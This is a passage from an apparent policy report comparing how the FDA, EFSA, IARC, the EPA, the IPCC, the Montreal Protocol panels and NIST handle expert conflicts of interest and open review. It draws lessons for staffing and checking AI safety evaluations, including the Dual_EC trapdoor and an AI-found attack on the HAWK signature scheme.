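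In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit the appointment of company employees to its committees. The commissioner, Martin Makary, said their membership "represents a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans." Company employees could still attend and present their views like anyone else.

A 1997 law requires most of the industry seats on FDA advisory committees, according to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*, so the FDA can remove only the others. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, Kanter said the central and perhaps harder problem was the industry ties of the scientific members, who vote, unlike the industry representatives.

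Other changes had a greater effect on who advises the government on medicines. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed members of several committees, notably those on vaccines, and appointed new ones. He has repeatedly said that advisory committees had serious conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *GAO calls on FDA to finalize guidance on adcomm*. In 2025, while it was restricting industry's non-voting seats, the FDA also took advice at five meetings of what it calls expert panels. Officials say these panels are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets rules on balanced membership and open meetings.

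Patient and consumer representatives can have ties to industry too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 FDA meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 per cent, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Many of these ties weren't mentioned at the meeting. The disclosure form has no direct question about them, and the section where they belong, "Other Involvements", makes up about 2 per cent of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties affected votes.

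In a survey of more than 400 current and former FDA advisory committee members, 67 per cent wanted experts with conflicts of interest to take part without voting, 23 per cent would let them vote, and 10 per cent would exclude them, according to HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. The firm behind the survey, 3D Communications, prepares companies for such meetings, and many of the respondents have presumably had conflicts of their own. But they have also seen what a committee misses when the person who knows most about a drug is excluded.

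### Bans and cooling-off periods in European food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses pesticides, additives, genetically modified crops and other products in the food chain. Panels of outside scientists write its opinions, and EU officials and governments use these to decide what companies may sell. EFSA adopted its current independence policy in June 2024, and its main rules are stricter than the FDA's:

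- *Shares and jobs.* Panel members can't hold shares in a company that EFSA's work affects, or work for one. The size of the holding doesn't matter, so EFSA would have turned away the FDA member with $25,000 in shares. EFSA applies the same approach to campaign groups and other lobbying organisations.
- *Recent work.* Scientists must wait two years after consulting for a company, managing one or sitting on its scientific advisory board, if the work fell within the panel's remit. An EFSA paper from 2023 gives a longer period, five years, for chairs and vice-chairs.
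- *Research money.* Private funding can make up at most 25 per cent of the research budget of the scientist and their team in the relevant field.
- *Disclosure.* Scientists declare their interests from the past five years and what share of their current earnings comes from organisations with a stake in EFSA's work. EFSA publishes the declarations.
- *Waivers.* EFSA can grant them only for working groups and certain review meetings, and never for shares or jobs. A scientist with a waiver can't chair the group or lead the drafting.

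Companies' scientists can still address a panel as "hearing experts", who present specific information and have no other role.

Critics think the rules on recent work and research money are too narrow, because they cover only work within a panel's own remit and most large food and chemical companies have products in several fields. If a toxicologist advised a chemical company on a pesticide last year and now wants to join the panel on food additives, EFSA may see no conflict, because another panel handles pesticides. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that investigated the drafting of the EU's AI code, would see one, because EFSA assesses the company's industry.

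Using its broader definition, the group found that 46 per cent of EFSA's panel members had financial conflicts in 2017, a figure cited in Greens/EFA's *We want to get rid of conflict of interests*. It had counted nearly 60 per cent in 2013. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment errors* (2017) reports that the European Parliament had asked EFSA four years in a row to apply the cooling-off period to all the companies it regulates.

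EFSA replied that the critics' definition was too broad. In its view, an interest is not necessarily a conflict, because the experience that creates the interest often makes someone an expert. It also said that it would lose roughly twice as much expertise under one of the stricter rules being discussed as it had under the two-year cooling-off period.

The 46 per cent is a count of ties and doesn't measure how anyone judged a product. But Pham-Kanter's results give the critics some support. She looked at ties to the company whose drug was under review, without asking whether the money was for work on that drug. If the toxicologist's former client now wants approval for an additive, the toxicologist has a recent tie to the applicant, even though the work concerned a pesticide. If the client has nothing before the panel, EFSA's narrower view seems reasonable. A rule based on the applicant instead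 of the subject would distinguish between these cases, though EFSA would have to check its members' ties again for every application.

### The cancer agency's invited specialists

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to judge whether a substance can cause cancer. They review the published studies, write up the evidence and classify the substance, for example as "carcinogenic to humans" or "possibly carcinogenic to humans". IARC seeks the people who know most about each substance, but some of them have worked for the substance's manufacturers.

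It therefore has a separate role, the invited specialist, for experts with conflicts. Invited specialists attend the meeting and share what they know, but they can't vote on the category. They also can't chair the meeting or a subgroup, or draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data, according to IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018). The limit on drafting matters because whoever writes the first summary of a study decides which of its weaknesses to mention, and the group's members spend days working from that text before they vote.

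A company or campaign group can send an observer, but observers may speak only when the chair invites them, usually after the scientists have discussed the data. They can't speak while the group decides on the category, and IARC tells them not to try to influence the outcome. At a 2018 meeting on IARC's own methods, one observer worked for a consultancy that the American Beverage Association had paid to prepare comments and send her. IARC printed this beside her name. It also asks anyone who knows of an undisclosed conflict to report it, which is an easy way to check what participants say about themselves.

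The rule also applies to experts paid by campaign groups. When IARC assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, its only invited specialist was a retired US government scientist who received a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group.

The American Chemistry Council, which represents the chemical industry, complained that IARC relegates experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status, apparently because it believes they have inherent conflicts of interest. The council also wanted public comment and independent peer review before IARC finalises an assessment. That is a good request whatever the council's motives, because a group without financial ties can still make mistakes.

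Corporate Europe Observatory urged EFSA to copy IARC's system, and said the glyphosate dispute had shown that system to be robust. In 2015 IARC called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic to humans", and EFSA then found it unlikely to cause cancer in people. But IARC uses only studies that anyone can obtain, while EFSA also had unpublished ones from manufacturers. The disagreement therefore can't show which body had the better rules for its experts, but it does show that a company can influence an assessment by supplying the data, even if none of the scientists has ever taken its money.

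### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

In the United States, a rule against conflicts of interest once gave industry more seats on the advisory committees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA had 22 of these committees in 2017, and they reviewed the science behind its limits on air pollution, pesticides and chemicals. Many members were university researchers, and some had EPA grants.

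The EPA had long allowed its grant recipients to serve on its advisory committees if they kept out of matters concerning their own grants. This practice followed the federal government-wide ethics rules, which distinguish general questions from those about a particular organisation. The D.C. Circuit's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020) quotes two examples from those rules. A chemist at a company developing an AIDS vaccine may advise on standards for all AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards affect the company only as one of many. But a university employee may not help the government evaluate that university's work under a grant.

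On 31 October 2017 the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, issued a directive that barred anyone with a current EPA grant from all the agency's committees. According to DTN's *EPA Science Board Directive Defeated* (2020), he said members of three committees had received up to $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving. He announced that committee members would from then on be "financially independent from the agency". The directive exempted state, tribal and local governments with EPA grants, and it did not bar people who received money from the companies the EPA regulates.

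Pruitt's concern had some basis, because a scientist who depends on an agency for money may hesitate to tell it that a study it favours is weak. But a research grant mostly pays for laboratory work and staff, and the EPA awarded its grants by competition and could not dictate the results. An industry consultant, by contrast, earns personal income from a client with a direct interest in the limit under discussion.

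The EPA applied the directive quickly. According to the scientists who sued, members received emails asking them to confirm that they had grants, and those who confirmed were soon told that they were off their committees. GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) compared two of the committees on the last day of the Obama administration with the same two about 15 months later.

| | 19 January 2017 | 31 March 2018 |
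|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board: academics | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors: academics | 11 of 17 (65%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors: government | 3 | 6 |
| Board of Scientific Counselors: industry | 1 | 3 |

The directive didn't cause all of this. The period began nine months before Pruitt issued it, and some members of the Board of Scientific Counselors had reached their term limits. The directive also called for more members from state, tribal and local government and from different parts of the country. But ordinary turnover doesn't explain the change either, since the share of academics on both boards stayed almost level in the same months after the 2009 change of president.

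The EPA told GAO that it had meant to reduce the number of academics because 77 per cent was too many from one group, and that the new Science Advisory Board was better balanced. This reasoning treats academics as an interest group, although they don't share a financial interest in how much ozone the law allows. The auditors also found that officials had appointed 20 members to two committees in 2018 without the usual document explaining why staff considered them the best candidates. Ethics officials had not signed off 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms the auditors examined, so the agency was neglecting its ordinary checks for conflicts while it banned grant holders.

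Scientists and campaign groups challenged the directive in three federal courts. Judges in Washington and Massachusetts dismissed the first two cases in 2019, ruling that courts could not review such a decision, but appeal courts reversed both rulings. In New York, the Natural Resources Defense Council won in February 2020. The judge found that the EPA had not explained why a complete ban would improve on its existing case-by-case checks, and she struck down the ban on 15 April.

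Six days later the appeal court in Washington ruled unanimously that courts could review the directive. In the directive, the EPA had accepted that choosing the most qualified people served the public interest. Judge David Tatel wrote in the opinion, quoted in E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down 'resounding win for science'*, that the agency had never considered that a ban on grant holders might keep those people out. Winning a competitive EPA grant is decent evidence that someone knows the subject.

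The EPA did not appeal the New York ruling and returned to its earlier policy. It accepted that any future ban would need a formal ethics regulation, agreed with the government's ethics office. But the ruling did not require the EPA to reopen its appointments, so the members who had joined under the ban kept their seats.

Administrations of both parties have since changed the EPA's advisory panels more directly, by dismissing all their members. President Biden's EPA administrator did this to the Science Advisory Board and the committee on clean air in 2021, and the second Trump administration did the same in January 2025. Conflict rules do little to protect a panel's independence if the head of the agency can replace everyone on it.

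### Forty specialists and twelve seats

An invented example shows the drawbacks of the different rules. Suppose a government body needs a panel of 12, and 40 people in the country are qualified. Thirty have industry ties, six with each of five companies, and the other ten have none. Experts with ties are as good as the rest.

If the body excludes everyone with a tie, it can fill only ten of its 12 seats and has to leave the other two empty or give them to people who know less. It also has no choice among the ten, so if none of them understands computer security, the panel will lack that expertise. On average, it will have excluded nine of the 12 best specialists.

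The body could instead choose the 12 best people and rely on recusal. About nine of them would have ties to the five companies. Recusal works well when the panel discusses one company's product, because only about two members leave. When it discusses a standard for all five companies, nine have to leave and only three remain. American ethics rules avoid this by letting company employees stay for general questions, but then people with a stake in the standard hold three quarters of the votes on it.

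With non-voting seats, the body could appoint eight of the ten candidates without ties as voting members. It could then choose four advisers from the 30 candidates with ties, looking for skills the voting members lack.

| Rule | Can vote on one company's product | Can vote on a standard for all five | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 10 | 10 | Two empty seats and no choice of members |
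| Recusal | About 10 | About 3 | Too few members for general questions |
| Non-voting seats | 8, with 4 advisers | 8, with 4 advisers | Advisers may still sway the voters |

A two-year cooling-off period would exclude fewer candidates. If six of the 30 ties were to jobs that ended more than two years ago, the body would have 16 candidates for its 12 seats.

The same figures show how the EPA's ban could help industry. Suppose eight of the ten untied specialists have research grants from the government body, and nobody else does. A ban on grant holders would leave 32 candidates, 30 of them with industry ties. The share with ties would rise from 75 to 94 per cent, although the rule doesn't mention industry.

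Of these arrangements, non-voting seats seem best for a small field, provided the body also adopts IARC's limit on drafting. Otherwise, a non-voting adviser could still write the text that the other members vote on.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

AI safety bodies also recruit from a small field in which ties to industry are common, as Abdalla and Abdalla found among computer science faculty. The example's figure of 30 in 40 may therefore be close to the true proportion for specialists in the most advanced models, although nobody has counted them.

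Recusal is harder in AI because so few companies develop the most advanced models. A standard for testing those models affects a handful of developers, each of which could gain or lose a great deal, whereas a standard for vaccine trials might affect dozens of manufacturers only a little each. If an AI safety body copied the American exemption for general questions, a developer's employee could vote on the rules for her employer and its four or five competitors.

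Excluding industry experts may also mean losing more knowledge in AI than in medicine. A company that wants to sell a drug has to give the FDA its trial results, so a committee without industry scientists still sees the evidence. The British and American AI bodies have no right to demand such evidence from developers, whose staff have some of the knowledge the bodies need. This is a reason to hear from those staff, as IARC hears from its specialists, but they can contribute without a vote.

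Ties in AI may also be of the riskier kind. An engineer normally works for one developer and has shares in it, which is closer to the exclusive tie in Pham-Kanter's study than to the ties of a drug researcher who has run trials for many companies. The risk from computing credits is less certain. A professor who takes them from three rival developers may have little reason to favour any of them, but she may still be reluctant to support a rule that all three dislike. Pham-Kanter studied votes on single drugs, so her results don't show whether ties to several companies are harmless when the question concerns the whole industry.

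Shares are probably the hardest problem. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which people often keep when they leave, so a cooling-off period that starts when the job ends may expire while the financial interest is still growing. The sums can be very large. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale. A former engineer who still held $2 million in her old employer's shares would have 40 times the upper limit of the holding for which the FDA granted its waiver in January 2025. If a critical test report cut the share price by 5 per cent, she would lose $100,000, far more than a panel would pay her.

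Under EFSA's policy, an expert who holds shares in an AI developer would have to sell them before joining. This rule is clear and easy to check, but she may be unable to sell shares in a private company until the company arranges or permits a sale. A developer could then affect who is eligible to judge its models by choosing when to allow sales. An AI safety body could let her advise without a vote until she has sold, and publish the size of her holding as a range, as the FDA does in its waivers.

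AI safety bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute fund outside research, partly so that academics don't have to depend on developers. If a body treated its own grants as being as serious a conflict of interest as developers' grants, it would repeat the EPA's mistake and exclude many of the people it had helped to stay independent. It would do better to follow the EPA's older practice, which let grant holders serve as advisers but kept them out of decisions about their own grants.

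Even well-designed conflict-of-interest rules would be hard to evaluate in AI. Pham-Kanter could do her study because the FDA had kept records of 15 years of public votes and disclosures. AI safety bodies rarely put their technical choices to a recorded vote, and the EU panel's work on individual companies is confidential, so outsiders will have little to examine. To learn whether its conflict rules work, a body would have to start recording who gave what advice, and what ties they had, years before anyone could analyse the results.

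## Open review and industry experts in climate, ozone and cryptography

Some public bodies let people with a stake in a decision contribute, rather than excluding them or requiring recusal, and rely on others to catch false or self-serving claims. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes comments on its drafts from anyone who claims to be an expert. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, engineers whose companies used ozone-depleting chemicals helped to find substitutes. NIST, the parent agency of the American AI safety body, asks the public to try to break the encryption methods it may adopt as standards.

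### How the climate panel picks authors and reviews drafts

The IPCC assesses published studies for governments and does no research of its own. Its three working groups of authors cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to reduce emissions. The sixth and latest completed assessment ran from October 2015 to July 2023, according to the *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey*.

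Governments and observer organisations nominate IPCC authors. Each working group's bureau, a small committee that governments elect, then selects them, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. In 2018 the bureaux chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees. They look for expertise and a spread of regions and experience. The IPCC reports that 41 per cent of the first working group's experts came from developing countries or economies in transition, and that 63 per cent of its authors were new to the process. Authors are unpaid. They can work in affected industries, and an economist at the oil company Saudi Aramco co-led a chapter of the latest report on reducing emissions.

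An IPCC (2024) fact sheet sets out what happens to a draft:

1. The authors write a first draft, and experts comment on it.
2. The authors revise it and add a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
3. The authors revise again, and governments send written comments on the summary.
4. Governments meet, approve the summary line by line and accept the full report.

Reviewers of IPCC reports declare their own expertise. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025) told prospective reviewers of an IPCC report on cities that they didn't need to be professors or senior scientists. Reviewers have to agree not to quote or distribute the drafts, but when the IPCC publishes the final report, it also releases both drafts, all the comments and the authors' replies.

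The table combines the IPCC's count of comments on the sixth assessment with the number of authors, which Climate Service Center Germany (2023) lists by working group.

| Working group | Authors | First draft | Second draft | Final government review | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 234 | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Effects of climate change | 270 | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
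| Reducing emissions | 278 | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |

A final report combining the three drew 6,841 more comments, bringing the total to 206,478. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. The physical science report required 74,849 replies, or about 320 per author.

Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who take no part in the drafting, according to the IPCC (2024). They make sure that the authors consider the comments properly and that the text reflects real scientific disputes. An oil company that sends in 500 objections gains nothing from the number, because reviewers have no votes and the authors can reject each objection with a reason that anyone can later read.

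Requiring replies to review comments doesn't ensure that the replies are good. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. During the review, Japan's government had asked how certain this was. The writing team replied that it had made appropriate revisions, but it left the date in. When the mistake became a scandal in 2010, outsiders could see from this exchange where the review had failed. The world's science academies held an inquiry that year and urged review editors to use their authority more fully. Readers of the International AI Safety Report couldn't trace a mistake in this way because its reviewers' comments are private.

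### Years of work and a negotiated summary

The IPCC's procedure is slow. The sixth assessment took almost eight years, much of it spent on planning, writing and several extra reports. The physical science report alone took more than two years from the start of its first expert review in April 2019 to its approval in August 2021. An assessment of AI models on that timetable would mostly describe models no longer in use. The burden on authors is also growing. The number of review comments rose by more than 260 per cent between the fourth and sixth assessments, while author teams grew much more slowly.

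The other drawback comes at the end, when governments go through the summary. Gulf News' *234 scientists spent years working on United Nations report for free* describes how more than 700 scientists and delegates took part in approving the physical science report, by video because of the pandemic. Governments decide by consensus, so a determined delegation can hold up a sentence until the others soften it. The authors attend and can object to wording that contradicts their chapters, but they can't easily stop governments from cutting material.

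In 2014, for example, governments removed about three quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on which that text was based, protested in an open letter. He pointed out that many delegates also negotiated climate treaties, so they had a reason to delete anything that might weaken their negotiating position. The chapter itself did not change, and anyone could compare it with the summary.

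Governments may also influence authors indirectly. In the latest IPCC report on reducing emissions, authors accepted comments on the summary more often when they came from their own country's government. Survey evidence suggests the reason is authors' career prospects rather than direct pressure. Researchers could detect this pattern only because the IPCC published the comments.

In return, governments find it hard to dismiss a summary they have approved line by line, which matters for a treaty that needs nearly every country's agreement. Line-by-line approval is less useful to an AI safety body that wants to know whether a test works. Such a body could adopt the IPCC's written replies to reviewers without adopting the approval process. Participation in the panel is also uneven. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) counted 89 of the 195 member countries at the October 2025 session in Lima,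 although that session had no summary to approve.

### The engineers who used the ozone chemicals

The IPCC's method attracts few engineers from industry. Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, argued in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002) that this had made the IPCC's early advice on reducing emissions broad, vague and of little practical use. He thought the IPCC should learn from the Montreal Protocol's technical panels.

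The treaty dealt mainly with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, blow foam and clean electronics. In the 1970s chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1979 the Rand Corporation estimated that the United States could eliminate at most 25 per cent of its CFC use, whatever the price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the figure at 50 per cent. Industry was the main source of technical knowledge, and people who thought deeper cuts were possible couldn't prove it.

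In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. The next year they set up a panel to review the available technology. Its organisers decided that the people who knew most worked for companies, and grouped them by how CFCs were used. The panel's 1989 report summarised five detailed reports on subjects such as refrigeration, foams and solvents, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Most members came from companies that used CFCs. The panel at first excluded CFC producers, which had a long record of obstruction, but admitted them in 1990.

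In the work on solvents, the engineers helped find alternatives to a CFC used to clean circuit boards. Factories solder parts to the boards with a chemical called flux, which leaves a residue. Electronics companies normally washed this off with the CFC, partly because of American military specifications. Engineers found that they could clean many boards with water or a solvent from citrus peel, and they developed fluxes that left so little residue that the boards needed no cleaning. Production engineers could also judge whether these methods, which a regulator might only have read about, would work on a line making thousands of boards a day.

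The panel repeatedly told governments that they could cut CFCs further and faster than people had believed, and it was usually right or slightly too cautious. By 2002 the world had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent. An IPCC report from 2000, *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, states that the phase-out went faster and cost less than people had expected during the negotiations.

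### Why would a company help to ban its own chemicals?

Parson thinks the law was the main reason. Companies already had to halve their CFC use and expected the limits to tighten. They needed substitutes, and even the largest couldn't assemble as many specialists as the panel had. The 1979 studies offer a rough test of this explanation, because they drew on much the same industry when no general phase-out was coming. The experts' advice in those studies supported the companies' view that deep cuts were unrealistic. The comparison is imperfect because by 1988 scientists had also discovered the Antarctic ozone hole and companies had done more research.

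The members also had different interests. Companies selling a new solvent wanted a quick change, while those that would have to buy it wanted to keep costs down. Sellers of competing substitutes had an incentive to point out each other's weaknesses. Since all the members understood the chemistry, the others would probably catch an exaggerated claim during the meeting. They could also test most claims in their own factories, such as whether a board came out clean.

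Competition could also do harm. Members held information back when they thought a judgement would bring large gains or losses to particular companies. If they thought they could block further limits altogether, they didn't take the work seriously, and the reports were weak. So the panel needed members who all accepted that they had to find a solution, even though they disagreed about which one.

The engineers' advice was good, but it may have worked so well partly because it suited powerful companies. The largest CFC makers were best placed to sell the substitutes, which could earn them much more than CFCs. Many of these substitutes also damaged the ozone layer, though far less, and governments later had to phase them out.

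### Methyl bromide

The treaty's experience with methyl bromide supports that suspicion. Farmers put this gas into the soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The gas also destroys ozone. In the 1990s the treaty's parties asked a committee of experts how far farmers could do without it. The committee resembled the earlier ones, except that its members included methyl bromide producers who had no plans to sell anything else.

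Producers and many users pressed the committee to conclude in its 1994 report that no alternatives existed, and attacked the report when it came out. The next year, most members thought a 50 per cent cut was feasible by 2001, while some thought 100 per cent was feasible and others only a few per cent. The panel's leaders said they were now facing the obstruction they had expected from CFC makers in 1989.

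In 1997 governments agreed that rich countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2005, but allowed exemptions where its loss would cause "significant market disruption". The test for CFCs had been whether a use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. The United States obtained an exemption of almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, about two fifths of its 1991 use. It still requested 15.7 per cent of the 1991 level for 2010, according to *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

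The producers on the committee and the American government share the blame for this. The producers made the committee's early advice vaguer and gave opponents of the ban a technical dispute to cite. But by 1998 the committee was reporting alternatives for 95 per cent of uses. The United States got its exemptions by relying on other research, including an analysis partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission.

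The committee later had stricter rules. According to a note the Ozone Secretariat wrote for a review of the committee, members with a financial or professional interest in an exemption had to withdraw from all discussion of it. Members' declarations of interest, which the Secretariat now publishes, also show ties on the other side, such as a member who leads a university team looking for alternatives to methyl bromide. Recusal can stop a producer from arguing for its own exemption, but it doesn't give the producer a reason to want the phase-out to succeed.

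### A random-number generator from the National Security Agency

The contributor with the greatest stake in NIST's cryptography work was another government agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). US law directs NIST to consult the NSA on security standards. The NSA has more expertise than almost anyone, and it protects official US communications. But it also breaks the encryption on foreign communications, so it can benefit from a standard with a weakness that nobody else has noticed.

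In 2006 NIST published a standard for random-number generators. These turn a secret starting number into a long stream that looks random, and computers use the stream to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. The NSA had contributed two of the standard's four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC).

Dual_EC uses two public points, P and Q, on a mathematical object called an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. In each round, the generator does the following:

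1. It multiplies P by its current secret number and takes a new secret number, s, from the result.
2. It multiplies Q by s.
3. It outputs most of one coordinate of the point sQ, leaving out 16 bits.

Whoever chose the points could have made P by multiplying Q by a number d, and kept d. After seeing one output, that person could try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to recover sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which is the point from which the generator takes its next secret number. The person could then predict all later output. Cryptographers call such hidden knowledge a trapdoor.

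The NSA chose P and Q, the points used in the random number generator Dual_EC. Cryptographers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2005, before NIST published the standard. In 2006 other cryptographers showed that the generator's output wasn't properly random, and that flaw alone should have disqualified it. NIST kept it at the NSA's urging. The standard gave a method for choosing other points, but a product had to use the NSA's points to pass official validation. More than 50 validated products or components included Dual_EC.

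In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC, as Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, recounts. Outside reviewers had warned about Dual_EC eight years earlier, but NIST did not have to act on their warnings.

### What the 2014 review recommended

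NIST's standing advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, asked seven outside experts what had gone wrong in the agency's development of cryptographic standards. The seven included academics and people from Google, Microsoft and Visa. The federal law on advisory committees prevented them from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one, and the committee published them all in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

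Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, considered it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor. He thought NIST had acted in good faith but deferred to the NSA, partly because it had no elliptic curve specialist on its staff. NIST staff told the experts that they had asked whether a trapdoor existed, when they should have asked whether to standardise something that could have one.

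The committee recommended that NIST:

- document how it develops each standard, and involve more academics and companies
- use open competitions where they are suitable
- hire more technical experts, so it can judge difficult questions for itself
- take advice from the NSA only if it can assess that advice and reject it when necessary
- seek changes to the duty to consult the NSA where that duty limits its independence.

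Felten also suggested that NIST could have picked P and Q at random in a public ceremony, which would have shown everyone that nobody had a trapdoor.

These measures did not exclude the NSA, and excluding it would have meant losing useful advice. In the 1970s the agency had suggested changes to the Data Encryption Standard that protected it against an attack outside researchers did not yet know about. It had also pushed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break. NIST needed enough expertise to accept the protective changes and reject the shorter key.

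In February 2015, NIST (2015) reported back to the committee on its recommendations, and that June it removed Dual_EC from the standard.

### Inviting everyone to attack

NIST had already used a better process to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects most internet traffic. Between 1997 and 2000 it held an open contest in which fifteen teams submitted designs and anyone, including the rival teams, could try to break them. Two Belgians created the winning design. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the seven experts, called this process a prime example of openness.

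NIST is running a similar contest for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It wants ones that would withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures in use today. In December 2025, Liu encouraged people to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025). NIST posts all relevant comments in full. In May 2026, nine candidates reached the third round, including HAWK (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

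HAWK withstood review until July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. A researcher with no special knowledge of this kind of cryptography occasionally guided the model, which found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that human reviewers had missed for two years.

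Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would have restored its security but made it uncompetitive with the other candidates.

Anthropic stood to gain from the result, which advertised a model it sells, but this didn't matter much because other people could check the attack. The company released code that attacks HAWK-256, the smallest version of HAWK and a practice target. According to The Hacker News (2026), the program takes an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It then signs a message with the recovered key, and NIST's own software checks the signature. The attack reduces the work from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

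The code doesn't work on the larger versions that NIST was considering for real use, which remain impractical to break, so reviewers have to rely on mathematics for those. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that finding a key is no harder than solving a standard problem of about half the original size a limited number of times. A proof takes more effort to check than a program, but HAWK's designers had the skill to check it and a strong reason to look for a mistake.

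Anthropic's second result, a faster attack its model found on a weakened form of AES, was harder to check. The attack would still take far too long to run. The model needed about a week to find it, and the company's researchers, who weren't cryptographers, spent several hundred hours over nearly a month verifying it. Anthropic expects AI to produce results faster than people can verify them. If so, a contest open to everyone could bring in more claims than its reviewers can handle, and whoever submits the most could take up most of the reviewers' time.

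### Can outsiders check an AI evaluation?

Outsiders found serious weaknesses in both Dual_EC and HAWK. HAWK's designers would have lost all credibility if they had ignored a working attack, whereas NIST could accept the NSA's assurances and proceed with Dual_EC. Open participation therefore needs a body that must respond to objections and has staff who understand them. It also needs claims that others can test, and people with the skill and motive to test them. Participants who are supposed to solve a problem, as in the ozone panels, need a reason to want it solved.

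An AI safety body would struggle to meet all these conditions. CAISI has a few dozen staff, who depend on developers for knowledge much as NIST's cryptographers depended on the NSA. Three things an outsider would need for a proper check are also often secret.

Nobody outside the company and a few government offices can run a model before its release. A safety body could first try its method on a model that anyone can download, as the Network did in its first joint test, and publish everything. Outsiders could then repeat the test and find faults in the method, but they still couldn't tell whether the testers had applied it well to the unreleased model.

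If a body publishes its test questions, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score less meaningful. Cryptographers handle a similar problem by publishing the method and keeping only the key secret. Unlike a key, which is just a random number, a test question can be badly written or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so someone has to check the questions too. A body with 1,000 secret questions could show a random 50 to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. If a tenth of the questions were faulty, the reviewers would have a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty question. The body could also publish old questions when it stops using them.

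Cryptographers also haven't settled how to handle results that are too dangerous to publish. Anthropic could publish its attack on HAWK because nobody was using the system, and in the same article it asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system that people rely on.

The ozone panels are a better guide than the open contests for handling dangerous results. Their groups worked in private, and members with similar knowledge but different interests checked each other's work. An AI safety body could show its most sensitive tests to security-cleared academics, another government's testers and perhaps engineers from competing developers. Google's engineers would probably notice a test that made OpenAI's models look better than they are. They would have less reason to object to a test that was too easy for every developer, just as no methyl bromide producer had a reason to speed up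 the phase-out. So the group would also need someone whom a lenient test would harm, such as a specialist from a hospital or bank that relies on the models.

EU law gives developers of the most advanced models a reason to help, because they must assess the models' risks and so benefit from tests that work at a reasonable cost. Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States doesn't give them this reason.

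Secrecy doesn't prevent an AI safety body from answering comments on its methods, as long as it removes dangerous details first. NIST already publishes the comments on its zero drafts, though it hasn't promised to reply to each one. Replying would also be manageable. The first draft of the EU's code for general-purpose AI drew about 354 feedback forms, or about 27 for each of the 13 experts in charge. Many forms contained several points, but the unpaid scientists who wrote the IPCC's physical science report had about 320 comments each to answer.
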